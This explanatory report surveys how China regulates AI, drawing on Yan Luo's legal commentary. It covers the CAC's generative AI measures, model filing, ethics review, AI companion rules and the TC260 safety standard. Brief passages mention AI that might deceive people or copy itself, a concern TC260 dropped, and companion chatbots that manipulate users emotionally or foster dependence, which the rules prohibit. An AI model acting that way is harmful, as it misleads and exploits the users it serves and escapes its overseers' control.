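# Yan Luo on how China regulates AI, compared with the European Union and the United States

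## Yan Luo's writings and the layers of Chinese AI regulation

China regulates artificial intelligence (AI) through Communist Party policy, three general laws on networks and data, a growing set of agency rules that each cover one technology, and technical standards. It has no single AI statute, whereas the European Union put its main requirements into one regulation, the AI Act of 2024. China's lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a party and state body that controls online content. Yan Luo, a partner at the law firm Covington & Burling, has explained this system to companies since 2023, mostly in short pieces with co-authors. None covers the whole system, though a February 2024 overview by Luo and Wanyu Zhang comes closest.

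Luo came to AI from data protection. *Covington promotes data lawyer in Beijing* (Clark, 2019) reported her promotion to partner, at which time she worked mainly on privacy and cybersecurity, but also on antitrust and trade law. She now divides her time between Beijing and Palo Alto, according to *Yan Luo*, a profile on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Earlier she was an intern at the Federal Trade Commission in Washington, and in Brussels she represented Chinese companies before the European Commission. Her biography on Inside Privacy, a Covington blog, lists as clients multinationals in cloud computing, consumer brands and finance that must follow Chinese rules, and Chinese technology companies that must follow European and American ones.

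That is an adviser's position, and it shapes the texts. In *A Practitioner's Guide To China's New Generative AI Reg*, Luo and Dan (2023) answer ten questions that a company might ask. They first sort companies into those that build AI in China for Chinese customers, those that build it abroad for Chinese customers, and those that build it in China for the world, because the legal risk differs so much between them. None of the ten questions is whether China should have these rules, and the texts do not address whether the controls on speech are justified. When Luo does judge the rules, she usually judges their clarity. In Inside Privacy (2025), she calls new rules on reporting cyber incidents "a welcome step" because they put thresholds and deadlines in one place. Zhang and Luo, in the overview for Covington, complain of "overlapping and sometimes inconsistent requirements".

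The texts on AI, in order:

- April 2023: Luo, Dan and colleagues (2023) on the CAC's draft rules for generative AI. The co-authors are Xuezi Dan, Vicky Liu and Nicholas Shepherd. Luo and Dan made many of the same points that month in a Stanford forum, DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*
- 14 July 2023: Luo, Dan and Ponder (2023), in *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*, on the final version of those rules.
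- 18 August 2023: the ten questions by Luo and Dan, in the legal news service Law360.
- August 2023: Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI Generated Content* (2023), on a technical guideline for marking AI output. The blog now lists it under Luo's name.
- 8 February 2024: the overview by Zhang and Luo.
- April 2024: a further Covington post, on China's "multifaceted approach".
- 18 March 2025: Covington's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025), also under Luo's name.
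- October 2025: Luo's post on the amended Cybersecurity Law, with contributions from Mingxin Liu.

In late July 2026, the October 2025 post was the newest on Luo's page at Inside Privacy, so her account does not cover the rules on AI ethics review and AI companions that Chinese agencies issued in spring 2026.

### Party, cabinet and ministries

Zhang and Luo start with what Chinese officials call "top-level design", in which the Communist Party sets the direction of policy and expects the government to follow it. They cite the Politburo, the party's highest political body, which met three times between March and July 2023. Two of those meetings produced directives that made the "safe" development of AI a national priority. Such directives guide the officials who write the rules, but contain nothing for companies to comply with.

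The next layer is the State Council, China's cabinet. Its New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 set the goal of making China a global centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth RMB 1 trillion (about $140 billion). The 14th Five-Year Plan, for 2021 to 2025, added a target of 7% yearly growth in research spending and named AI as one of seven priority fields. Such plans set targets for the state and its local governments, and affect companies mostly through subsidies and infrastructure.

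Zhang and Luo describe two aims of this policy. One is to build up the industry, above all its computing power and training data. In October 2023 the industry ministry and other agencies planned to reach 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). The ministry said the country had 197 exaflops that year, the second most in the world. The plan also called for 50 computing hubs. Beijing offered vouchers to make computing cheaper. Shanghai wanted more than 1,000 high-quality training datasets by 2025 for manufacturing, finance, shipping and other industries, and Shenzhen was building a public platform for Chinese-language data. The article appeared before these targets fell due.

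The government also wants to contain the political and social risks of AI, especially its influence on public opinion and its "capacity for social mobilization". To do this, it uses registration of algorithms with the CAC, security assessments before launch, and ethics reviews. Zhang and Luo write that, besides fighting misinformation and protecting data, the government means to "restrict access to information it deems sensitive or undesirable".

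The two aims conflict, and changes to the drafts show where regulators relaxed their demands. The CAC's draft of April 2023 would have required providers to verify users' real names and to retrain a model within three months so that it did not repeat illegal content. The final text dropped both requirements, along with a ban on profiling users, according to the July 2023 post on Inside Privacy. In April 2026, regulators also relaxed parts of the draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that offer continuous emotional interaction. They narrowed the draft's scope and changed a chapter title from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation", according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety China. They also tightened the protection of children.

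China has no separate AI regulator. Several agencies share the work, led by the CAC. Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese law and technology at Leiden, noted in the DigiChina forum that the CAC had held primary authority over online content since 2014, and that its draft on generative AI closely resembled what it had issued for other kinds of content. The Ministry of Science and Technology writes innovation strategy, funds research and issues ethics guidance. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy. A National Data Bureau, which the legislature approved in March 2023, sits inside the state planning commission and takes over some of the CAC's responsibility for data infrastructure. Zhang and Luo expected the bureau to matter but had little public information about it.

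Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a 2026 guide by other lawyers, adds the market regulator, which pursues misleading claims about AI products, and the police, who deal with AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences. The agencies often issue rules together. Seven of them issued the interim rules on generative AI (the Generative AI Measures) in July 2023, and Library of Congress' *China* (2023) lists the planning, education, science and industry authorities among the CAC's partners. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst who also took part in the Stanford forum, doubted that the CAC, an agency built to police content, had the technical skill to evaluate models.

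### Laws, rules and standards

Three statutes from the national legislature rank above the agencies' rules: the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, and the Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both in force since 2021. They bind companies directly. The legislature did not write them for AI, but they apply whenever an AI system handles personal information or other regulated data. Luo and Dan explain that a provider who breaks the Generative AI Measures faces the penalties in these three laws or in the law on scientific progress. If none of those laws applies, regulators can still issue a warning or order the provider to correct the violation. By amending these laws, the legislature can increase the penalties for breaking an AI rule without changing the rule itself.

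The agencies' own rules, mostly from the CAC, are also binding, and each covers one technology. Rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees online, took effect in 2022. They introduced algorithm filing and gave users the right to turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters media, followed in January 2023 and required labels on synthetic content. The Generative AI Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023, added duties on training data and made providers responsible for output as "content producers".

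Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, observed that the deep synthesis rules already covered almost everything in the generative AI draft, which replaced "virtual scenes" with "code" in the list of outputs. The CAC had written the earlier rules with deepfakes in mind, before ChatGPT arrived. Sheehan also saw a benefit in the repetition. The CAC reused the filing system from the 2022 rules for deep synthesis and then for generative AI, and this familiar tool let it draft quickly. Zhang and Luo likewise call Chinese AI governance "iterative". The labelling rules of September 2025 and the rules on AI companions of July 2026 follow the same pattern.

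Many of these provisions are loosely worded. Luo and her co-authors described parts of the Generative AI Measures as vague, "potentially by design", with room for later guidance. Much of that guidance comes from technical standards, not all of which are binding. According to Legal 500, mandatory national standards, which carry the prefix GB, have legal force. Recommended standards, marked GB/T, do not, although regulators often refer to them when judging compliance. The national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, writes most of the standards that matter in Luo's texts. Its technical guidance can be followed by mandatory standards. It issued a guideline on labelling in August 2023, and by March 2025 labelling had a mandatory standard. A document can also gain force because a regulator's procedure relies on it. Zhang and Luo describe a TC260 draft of October 2023 under which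 public generative AI services would have to undergo security assessments based on the committee's standards.

Covington's April 2024 phrase, a "multifaceted approach", fits this mixture well enough, but the parts differ in legal authority. A statute overrides an agency rule, and a company can in principle depart from a recommended standard if it meets the rule some other way.

### The amended Cybersecurity Law

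On 28 October 2025 the legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, combines the two aims that Zhang and Luo had described. The state is to support basic research, algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthen ethical norms and safety oversight.

Luo reads the amendment cautiously in Inside Privacy. She writes that it "signals strategic intent" but contains no detailed policy proposals or ways to carry them out, and she thinks that regulations or standards will probably follow. The lawyers writing in Legal 500 agree that Article 20 creates no detailed duties, but they give it more weight because it raises AI governance to the level of a statute and gives later AI rules a legal basis. In *Key amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law*, A&O Shearman expects AI governance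 to become a core part of cybersecurity compliance. These views are compatible, but Luo's is the most useful for a company deciding what to do in 2026, because Article 20 addresses the state and it is hard to see how a private business could violate it.

Fines for the most serious violations now reach RMB 10 million (about $1.4 million) for an organisation and RMB 1 million for an individual, which A&O Shearman describes as a ten-fold increase. According to DLA Piper's *China amendments to Cybersecurity Law effective 1 January 2026* (2025), the change was partly meant to bring penalties for general security failures closer to those in the two data laws. Regulators can also shut down a website or app after severe consequences such as a massive data leak. Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect* suggests that this power may deter operators more than any fine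 because it stops their revenue immediately.

What Luo and Dan wrote in 2023 implies that the higher fines could affect AI providers, though Luo's post does not link the fines to AI providers in particular. If the Generative AI Measures take their penalties from the Cybersecurity Law, a higher maximum fine in that law also raises the possible fine for some violations by AI services. It is uncertain how many, because the conduct must also breach a duty in the Cybersecurity Law that carries the larger fine.

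The amended law also widens the use of sanctions such as asset freezes. These used to apply only to foreign activity that harmed critical infrastructure, but now cover serious cases of any foreign conduct that endangers China's network security. A new article places cybersecurity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* traces this article to members who wanted the text to reflect Xi Jinping's vision more clearly. The party's direction of policy, which Zhang and Luo had placed above the legal system, is therefore now also in the statute.

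### Ethics review

In October 2023 the science ministry and nine other bodies published trial measures on ethics review across all of science, from animal experiments to algorithms. Article 4 requires organisations working in fields such as medicine, the life sciences and AI to set up an ethics committee if their research involves "sensitive S&T ethics areas", in the wording of CSET's English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Zhang and Luo pointed out that nobody had defined these areas, and advised companies to help shape the local rules that might define them. A company training a translation model, for example, could not tell from the text whether it needed a committee, which must have at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation.

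New measures specifically for AI followed in 2026. Ten bodies led by the industry ministry adopted them on 20 March and published them in early April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. They apply to AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. Article 9 requires universities, companies and other organisations engaged in AI work to establish ethics committees. The draft had asked for this only "where conditions permit", and AI Safety China notes that the final version omits the phrase.

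This may not resolve Luo's complaint, even though the duty no longer seems to depend on whether the work is sensitive. In the full translation, Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, organisations must set up their committees "in accordance with the relevant requirements of Article 4" of the 2023 measures, and Article 4 contains the undefined phrase. Geopolitechs takes the duty to cover every organisation that develops AI, and the deletion supports that reading, but a company that considers its work harmless could still argue that the old limit survives. The answer may matter less than it did in 2023, because Article 12 lets an organisation without a committee send its projects to an outside service centre for review.

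The 2026 measures are more definite about the riskiest work. An annex lists three kinds of project that need a second review by experts whom the authorities appoint:

- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision systems where safety or health is at stake.

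The first committee normally has 30 days to decide, and the experts have another 30. Projects on the list then undergo follow-up checks, generally at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for other projects.

There is limited evidence that these measures are the follow-up Luo predicted for the Cybersecurity Law, although SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European standards project in China, places them in that context. Article 1 of the measures names the law on scientific progress and two earlier ethics documents as the legal basis. The Cybersecurity Law appears by name only in Article 32, which, like the Generative AI Measures, relies on existing statutes for penalties. The industry ministry had also opened consultation on a draft before the 2026 version, so work on the measures began before Article 20 took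 effect.

For companies with a public chatbot, the most important provision may be the exemption in Article 26. A service may not need the second review if it already goes through filing or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis or generative AI, and if that procedure includes ethical requirements. The company would still need the first review, but the CAC's procedure before launch would be the main outside check on its product.

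## How a public AI service is cleared for launch

Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it normally has to assess the service's security, file its algorithm with the CAC and obtain a filing number. In practice, officials test the service and can refuse it, so the procedure works much like licensing, although the word "filing" suggests that the company only notifies the regulator.

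### Which services the rules cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China's Generative AI Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public within China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there, so a bank that uses a model only to summarise its own files is exempt.

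Article 22 defines a provider as any organisation or individual that uses generative AI to offer such services, including through a programming interface (API), which lets one company's software call another's model. In a July 2023 post on Inside Privacy, Luo, Dan and Ponder pointed out that this could cover both the developer of a model and the company that builds a product on it. A month later, Luo and Dan added that the Measures do not divide the duties between the two. They also warned that the limits of the exemption for internal use could be unclear, because the Measures do not define "the public" and regulators would probably decide case by case.

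Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, considered some unclear cases the same month in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). They argued that a company does not escape the rules just by selling to businesses. If a business customer uses the product to answer questions from the general public, regulators will probably treat it as a public service. A trial version may count as a public service once enough people are testing it. A company that "wraps" someone else's model in its own product may also be a provider. They had little regulatory practice to draw on, but the CAC has since confirmed the last point by registering apps built on other firms' models.

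The draft of April 2023 had been broader, covering research and development as well as use. It already referred to services for the public, as the law firm Han Kun's side-by-side comparison shows (*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, 2023), but Luo and her co-authors, in the April post on Inside Privacy (2023), could not tell whether "the public" included business customers. Zou and Zhang (2025) therefore somewhat overstate the change when they credit the public consultation with limiting the rules to public-facing services, in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*. The final text dropped the words on research and added the exemption. This settled whether the rules cover laboratories and purely internal tools, but not whether they cover products sold to businesses.

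### A trigger from the rules on forums

The CAC changed what triggers a review more than it changed the scope. Article 6 of the draft would have required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a product to the public. Article 17 of the final text requires an assessment and an algorithm filing only for services "with the attributes of public opinion or the capacity for social mobilization" (public-opinion services). On paper, a public tool that only designs logos could launch without an assessment or a filing.

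The Measures do not define this phrase, which also appears in provisions on security assessment that the CAC and the police ministry issued in November 2018. Those provisions cover forums, blogs, chat rooms, group chats, public accounts, short videos, livestreams and similar services, as well as any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or can mobilise people for a particular activity. The drafters were thinking of services through which one person can reach many others. A chatbot that answers a single user in private does not obviously belong on the list.

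Luo, Dan and Ponder said on Inside Privacy only that such channels "could be the focus of the regulators". 解 and 赵 advised companies to read the phrase broadly. In their experience, a service might qualify if it was open to the public, or if it let users comment or post. On that reading, almost every consumer chatbot needs an assessment, and the final text relaxed the draft much less than its wording suggests. The broad reading seems to have prevailed, since companies have now filed more than 1,200 services.

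### Assessment and filing on paper

Under the 2018 provisions, a company assesses its own service or hires someone to do it. The assessment covers areas such as user identity checks, protection of personal information and internal content review. It is due at launch, and again if new technology or a sharp rise in users greatly changes the service's influence on opinion, if illegal information spreads, or if local regulators demand it in writing.

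In 2023 companies could easily confuse this assessment with others. The Han Kun lawyers found that companies submitted the 2018 report through a police website, while the industry ministry ran a separate assessment for telecoms businesses and the CAC had another for online news. The draft of Article 17 had named the 2018 provisions, but the final text refers only to "relevant national provisions", so regulators could ask for more than the 2018 list.

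A company files its algorithm with the CAC through an online system. It first registers and describes who is responsible for algorithm safety. Once the CAC accepts this, the company submits the algorithm's type and field of use, a self-assessment report and a summary for publication. The deep synthesis rules extend the duty to "technical supporters", so a model's supplier may have to file as well as the company that runs the app.

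Article 17 borrows the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days after a service starts to file its algorithm. The draft Measures had required filing before launch, but the final text dropped that deadline. Luo and Dan still told companies that they had to complete both the assessment and the filing before launch. Their advice was sound, because regulators later created a procedure that requires approval before launch.

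### How filing works in practice

Officials call this procedure "large model filing" and treat it as separate from the algorithm filing, although both rest on Article 17. A guide for local companies, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps:

1. The company obtains a form from the CAC's provincial office.
2. It assesses its model and prepares a security assessment report, a privacy policy, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
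3. It gives the office test accounts, some with additional content filters and some without, which lets officials compare the filtered service with the model underneath.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, the company changes the model or the documents and submits them again.
5. The national CAC repeats the review and issues a filing number. A company that fails at this stage has to start again.

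Provinces began accepting these filings themselves. Shanghai's cyberspace administration announced on 30 April 2024 that it would do so (Mok 2024, *Shanghai Municipal Cyberspace Administration, Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing*).

An app that only calls a filed model through an API has an easier route. The local office registers it, and the company does not have to submit a security assessment report. Once the app is live, its operator must display the model's name and its filing or registration number. This partly answers Luo and Dan's earlier question about who must meet which requirements. The company that files the model goes through the full review, while those who build on it go through a lighter one.

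### Inspection, penalties and blocking

After a service is cleared, regulators can still inspect it under Article 19. The provider must explain the source, scale, type and labelling rules of its training data and how its algorithm works, and must give regulators technical help and data. Under the draft, companies would have had to disclose similar details as information that might affect users' trust or choices, but it was unclear to whom, according to the April post on Inside Privacy. Under the final text, providers disclose them to regulators as part of an inspection, and officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

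Article 21 borrows penalties from other statutes. Where those statutes provide none, regulators can go as far as suspending the service if the provider ignores an order to correct a violation or the case is serious. The CAC removed the draft's fines of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about $1,400 to $14,000), which would have cost most companies far less than a suspension.

Under Article 20, if a service offered in China from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC must notify the relevant bodies, which then take "technical measures and other necessary measures". Luo, Dan and Ponder write on Inside Privacy that this does not let regulators audit a foreign provider, but that the threat of blocking may push the provider to comply. They say regulators "may" act, whereas the Chinese text requires the CAC to notify those bodies. The difference is probably small, because the CAC itself decides whether a service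 has broken the rules.

### Three business models and one example

How much of this applies to a company depends on which of the three business models described by Luo and Dan it follows:

- "In China, for China": every step above applies to the company, and regulators can clearly inspect it.
- "Outside China, for China": the company may sell through an entity inside or outside the country. The Measures do not forbid Chinese users to use its service, but regulators can have it blocked.
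- "In China for the world": if the company keeps the service closed to the Chinese public, Article 2 seems to exempt it. Other rules then matter more, such as China's export restrictions on some interactive AI technology and its controls on sending data abroad.

The second model raises the hardest questions. Suppose an American developer supplies its AI model through an API to a Chinese firm, which sells a consumer chatbot under its own brand. Anyone in China can sign up, so the Chinese firm is a provider. The American developer may be one too, because Article 22 mentions programming interfaces. On the broad reading, a chatbot open to all also counts as a public-opinion service and needs an assessment and a filing.

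The Chinese firm cannot use the short registration route, because the American model has no filing number. It would need a full filing, if the CAC would accept a foreign model at all. The firm would then have to describe training data it has never seen and give officials access to the model without its extra filters. It could do neither without the developer's help, so it would need a contract that guarantees this help for the filing and any later inspection.

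If something goes wrong after launch, regulators can question the Chinese firm and suspend the chatbot. They probably cannot audit the developer, but they can have its API blocked, so the developer could lose the Chinese market. The Chinese firm therefore carries most of the legal risk, although the developer has most of the information.

A firm can reduce the problem by running a foreign open-source model itself, which at least lets it test and modify the model. Luo and Dan noticed that leading Chinese cloud companies were offering such models to local developers. A foreign company can also build its product on a Chinese model that already has a filing number.

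### What has happened since 2023

On 31 July 2023, before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT, according to 解 and 赵. It told the developers that they lacked the permits that deep synthesis services needed in China. Luo and Dan had this kind of removal in mind when they called the position of foreign models uncertain.

The first 11 models to pass under the Measures included products from Baidu, ByteDance, SenseTime and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* called them "approved", as did others who saw the filing as a permit. The numbers have grown quickly since. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give the year-end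 totals. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August 2026, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives the latest.

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

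Regulators cleared 497 services in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. They registered 520 apps in the same period, so registration, the lighter route, is now more common. This is to be expected as companies build on existing models instead of training their own.

Approval times are harder to establish. The 2022 rules allow 30 working days for an algorithm filing, but in August 2023 the Han Kun lawyers reported that it took two to three months because officials often asked for more documents. The Guangzhou guide gives no deadline for a model filing. The CAC's totals count only successful filings, so they don't show waiting times or the number of refusals.

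Apple is the best-known test case for a foreign company. Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026) reported in July that Apple's AI system had passed and that Apple would reportedly work with Baidu and Alibaba. In October, Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had also been cleared for use in the system, but that Apple had still not released it in mainland China, nearly two years after its launch elsewhere. Shanghai's regulator then extended the registration from iPhones to tablets and laptops. EconoTimes' *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops* (2026) gave December as the planned date for the first release, on iPhones. Apple may have spent part of those two years looking for partners, so the delay is a poor measure of how long the review took. The case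 shows that a foreign company can win approval with Chinese partners, but not that the CAC would clear a foreign model supplied from abroad, as in the example above.

The procedure does not keep every unlawful product off the market. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the CAC took action against more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is over six times the number of services and apps that regulators had cleared by October.

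### The same tool for AI companions

In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies also applied the assessment to AI companions, through interim measures that took effect on 15 July. The measures exclude customer service, work assistants and teaching tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). The existing rules still apply, so a companion app may also need the ordinary filing.

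The 2026 rules require assessments on much the same occasions as the 2018 provisions. A provider must assess its service and send a report to the CAC's provincial office before launch, after a major technical change, and when national security or the public interest may be at risk. The CAC can add other occasions. The 2018 provisions also required a new assessment after a large rise in users but gave no figure. The 2026 rules set the threshold at 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Services below these thresholds still need the launch assessment.

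The assessment's purpose has changed more than its procedure. The 2018 provisions addressed what users might say to one another or do together. The companion rules also address what a service might do to a single user in private. Providers must not encourage self-harm, manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions, make them dependent or damage their relationships with other people. The assessment report must therefore cover the users' ages, the time they spend on the service and the provider's response to a user in crisis.

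Because of these concerns, providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member, and they need a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other companion service. They must remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI. After every two hours of continuous use, they must display the time spent. If a user appears suicidal, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

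The agencies also want the industry to grow. The rules encourage companionship services for elderly people and provide for "sandbox" platforms where companies can test products, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Chen Liang, the dean of a Chinese school of AI law, told the newspaper that the rules would encourage companies to stop maximising engagement. It is too early to know whether this will happen. Provincial offices review the assessment reports in writing once a year, and much depends on how honestly companies describe their users.

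App stores provide a more immediate check because they must verify a companion app's assessment and filing before they list it. The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a provider RMB 10,000 to 100,000 in serious cases, and up to RMB 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. They can also order the provider to stop the service. The CAC had removed the same RMB 10,000 to 100,000 range from the generative AI draft.

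Latham & Watkins doubts that the new rules apply to foreign providers, because the rules do not mention them. If the chatbot in the earlier example were a companion app, the new duties would probably fall only on the Chinese firm, but regulators could still use Article 20 of the Generative AI Measures to have the American model blocked. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 included 133 new filings, one of which was for a human-like interaction service.

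## What the rules demand of data, outputs and labels

The content rules serve the three aims that Zhang and Luo named: restricting sensitive information, countering misinformation and protecting data. They apply at every stage, from a model's training data to the posts in which people share its output.

### Training data

Article 7 of the Generative AI Measures requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.) Providers may not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also improve the "authenticity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity" of the data. Article 8 covers annotation, the work of tagging examples so that a model can learn from them. Providers must write clear annotation rules, assess the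 quality of the annotations and check samples.

The April 2023 draft required the data to be accurate, objective and diverse, according to Inside Privacy. The final text only requires companies to improve the data, which is much easier to demonstrate. Even so, Luo, Dan and Ponder wrote on Inside Privacy that they could not tell how developers should carry out these duties or what documents would satisfy a regulator.

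TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, has since answered much of that question. The draft security requirements that Zhang and Luo described, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), became a technical document in February 2024. They then became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) gives the current text in English. These are its main numbers:

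| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random sample, no set size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
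| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The standard also specifies the records a company must keep. If it collects data from the web, it must log what it collected and respect the files website owners use to exclude crawlers. If it buys data, it needs a contract and the seller's commitments on source and quality. If it trains on users' conversations, it must keep a record of their permission and give them an easy way to opt out. The standard allows foreign data in "reasonable" combination with domestic data but sets no ratio.

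The national standard omits an earlier ban on training with information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. The ban appeared in both the 2023 draft and the February 2024 document, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A foreign news site therefore no longer seems to be off limits just because it is blocked, although its political coverage could still push it over the 5% limit.

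### Testing the model

The tests cover 31 risks. The first eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to subvert state power, harming the national image, promoting separatism and spreading pornography. Nine more are forms of discrimination. The rest are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

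A company cannot pass the test by making its model refuse every political question, because the test must include questions the model should answer about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A chatbot might have to explain how China's legislature is chosen, for example, but refuse to write a call to overthrow the government. In a test with 300 questions of each kind, it could wrongly refuse up to 15 and wrongly answer up to 15 and still pass.

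The 90% mark for answers applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, because that is how the standard defines model-generated content. A model could pass with 100 failures in 1,000 answers, which looks lenient for a system of censorship, but filters on the finished service can catch some of those failures. For this filtering, providers keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which they should update weekly, and classification models, which sort content by risk.

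Paul Triolo predicted in the DigiChina forum that keyword censorship would not work with generative AI, and that regulators would push companies to align the models themselves with official politics. The standard supports the second prediction, because it makes the safety of answers a main measure of quality during training, but it still uses keywords.

The 2023 draft would have barred providers from using any foundation model in research and development unless its maker had filed it with the regulator. In February 2024, TC260 narrowed this to services built on another company's model. The national standard drops the ban and only recommends that a service disclose which foundation model it uses. A public chatbot built on an unfiled foreign model would still need a full filing.

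TC260 also removed a passage on more distant dangers. The 2024 document had required providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help someone write malware or make biological weapons. None of these is among the 31 risks.

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, so it is not binding in itself. Its main text contains the 5% limit on sources and the 90% mark for answers, while the other pass marks appear in an appendix "for reference". But TC260 wrote the standard to support filing and registration, so a company that wants a filing number has good reason to meet all the pass marks. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. Large developers can probably meet the pass marks. The marks have not changed since the 2023 draft, and Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped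 to write the final version.

### Responsibility for answers

Article 9 makes a provider responsible as the producer of generated content, even though a user's request prompted it. If a chatbot writes a false report of an earthquake and the company finds out, Article 14 requires the company to stop generating and transmitting the report, delete it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and inform the regulator.

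Luo and her co-authors wrote that neither the Measures nor other Chinese regulations clearly defined "illegal content". The 2023 and 2024 TC260 texts do refer to rules on online content that list 11 types of illegal information and 9 types of "unhealthy" information. But the criticism still holds, because officials have wide discretion in deciding what harms the national image.

Helen Toner, then director of strategy at CSET and a member of OpenAI's board, pointed out in the DigiChina forum that the draft made a company offering its model through an API liable for everything the model produced, including problems caused by a client's design choices. The final Article 9 requires a service agreement that sets out each side's rights and obligations, but according to Inside Privacy, the Measures give no further guidance on its contents. A model developer and its client can therefore divide the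 costs, but it is unclear whether a regulator would respect that division.

Several duties became weaker between the draft and the final text, though less than a list of deletions suggests:

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct the problem, with no fixed deadline |
| Real names | Verify every user's identity | No general duty, but the security assessment covers identity checks |
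| Profiling | No profiling of users | No ban, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal data or store inputs in a way that can identify users |
| Training data | Ensure that it is accurate | Improve its accuracy |
| Accuracy of answers | Ensure that content is true and accurate | Under the national standard, reduce errors |

China relaxed the accuracy requirement in stages. TC260's draft of October 2023 still required that answers "shall not contain erroneous content", which no language model could guarantee. Four months later the committee asked only for technical measures to reduce errors, and the national standard repeats that wording.

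This history fits Luo's view that the vagueness of the Measures was "potentially by design". The agencies set a broad duty, and TC260 then worked out with companies what it should mean in practice. This lets officials adjust their demands without reissuing the Measures. It is harder on companies, which had to build products during the more than two years between the Measures and the national standard taking effect.

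### Have the accuracy duties held developers back?

In 2023 Toner expected the demands on training data to slow Chinese developers. She thought the demands might lead to better filtering tools, but that developers would more likely struggle to assemble datasets large enough to keep pace with foreign competitors. Kimball Chen, a student editor at DigiChina, argued that because language models learn patterns and have no built-in test of truth, a duty to give accurate answers would force Chinese companies to spend more on moderation than Western rivals and might discourage them from launching products. Chen added that the draft did not define truth, even though a partial answer, for instance, can mislead as badly as a false one.

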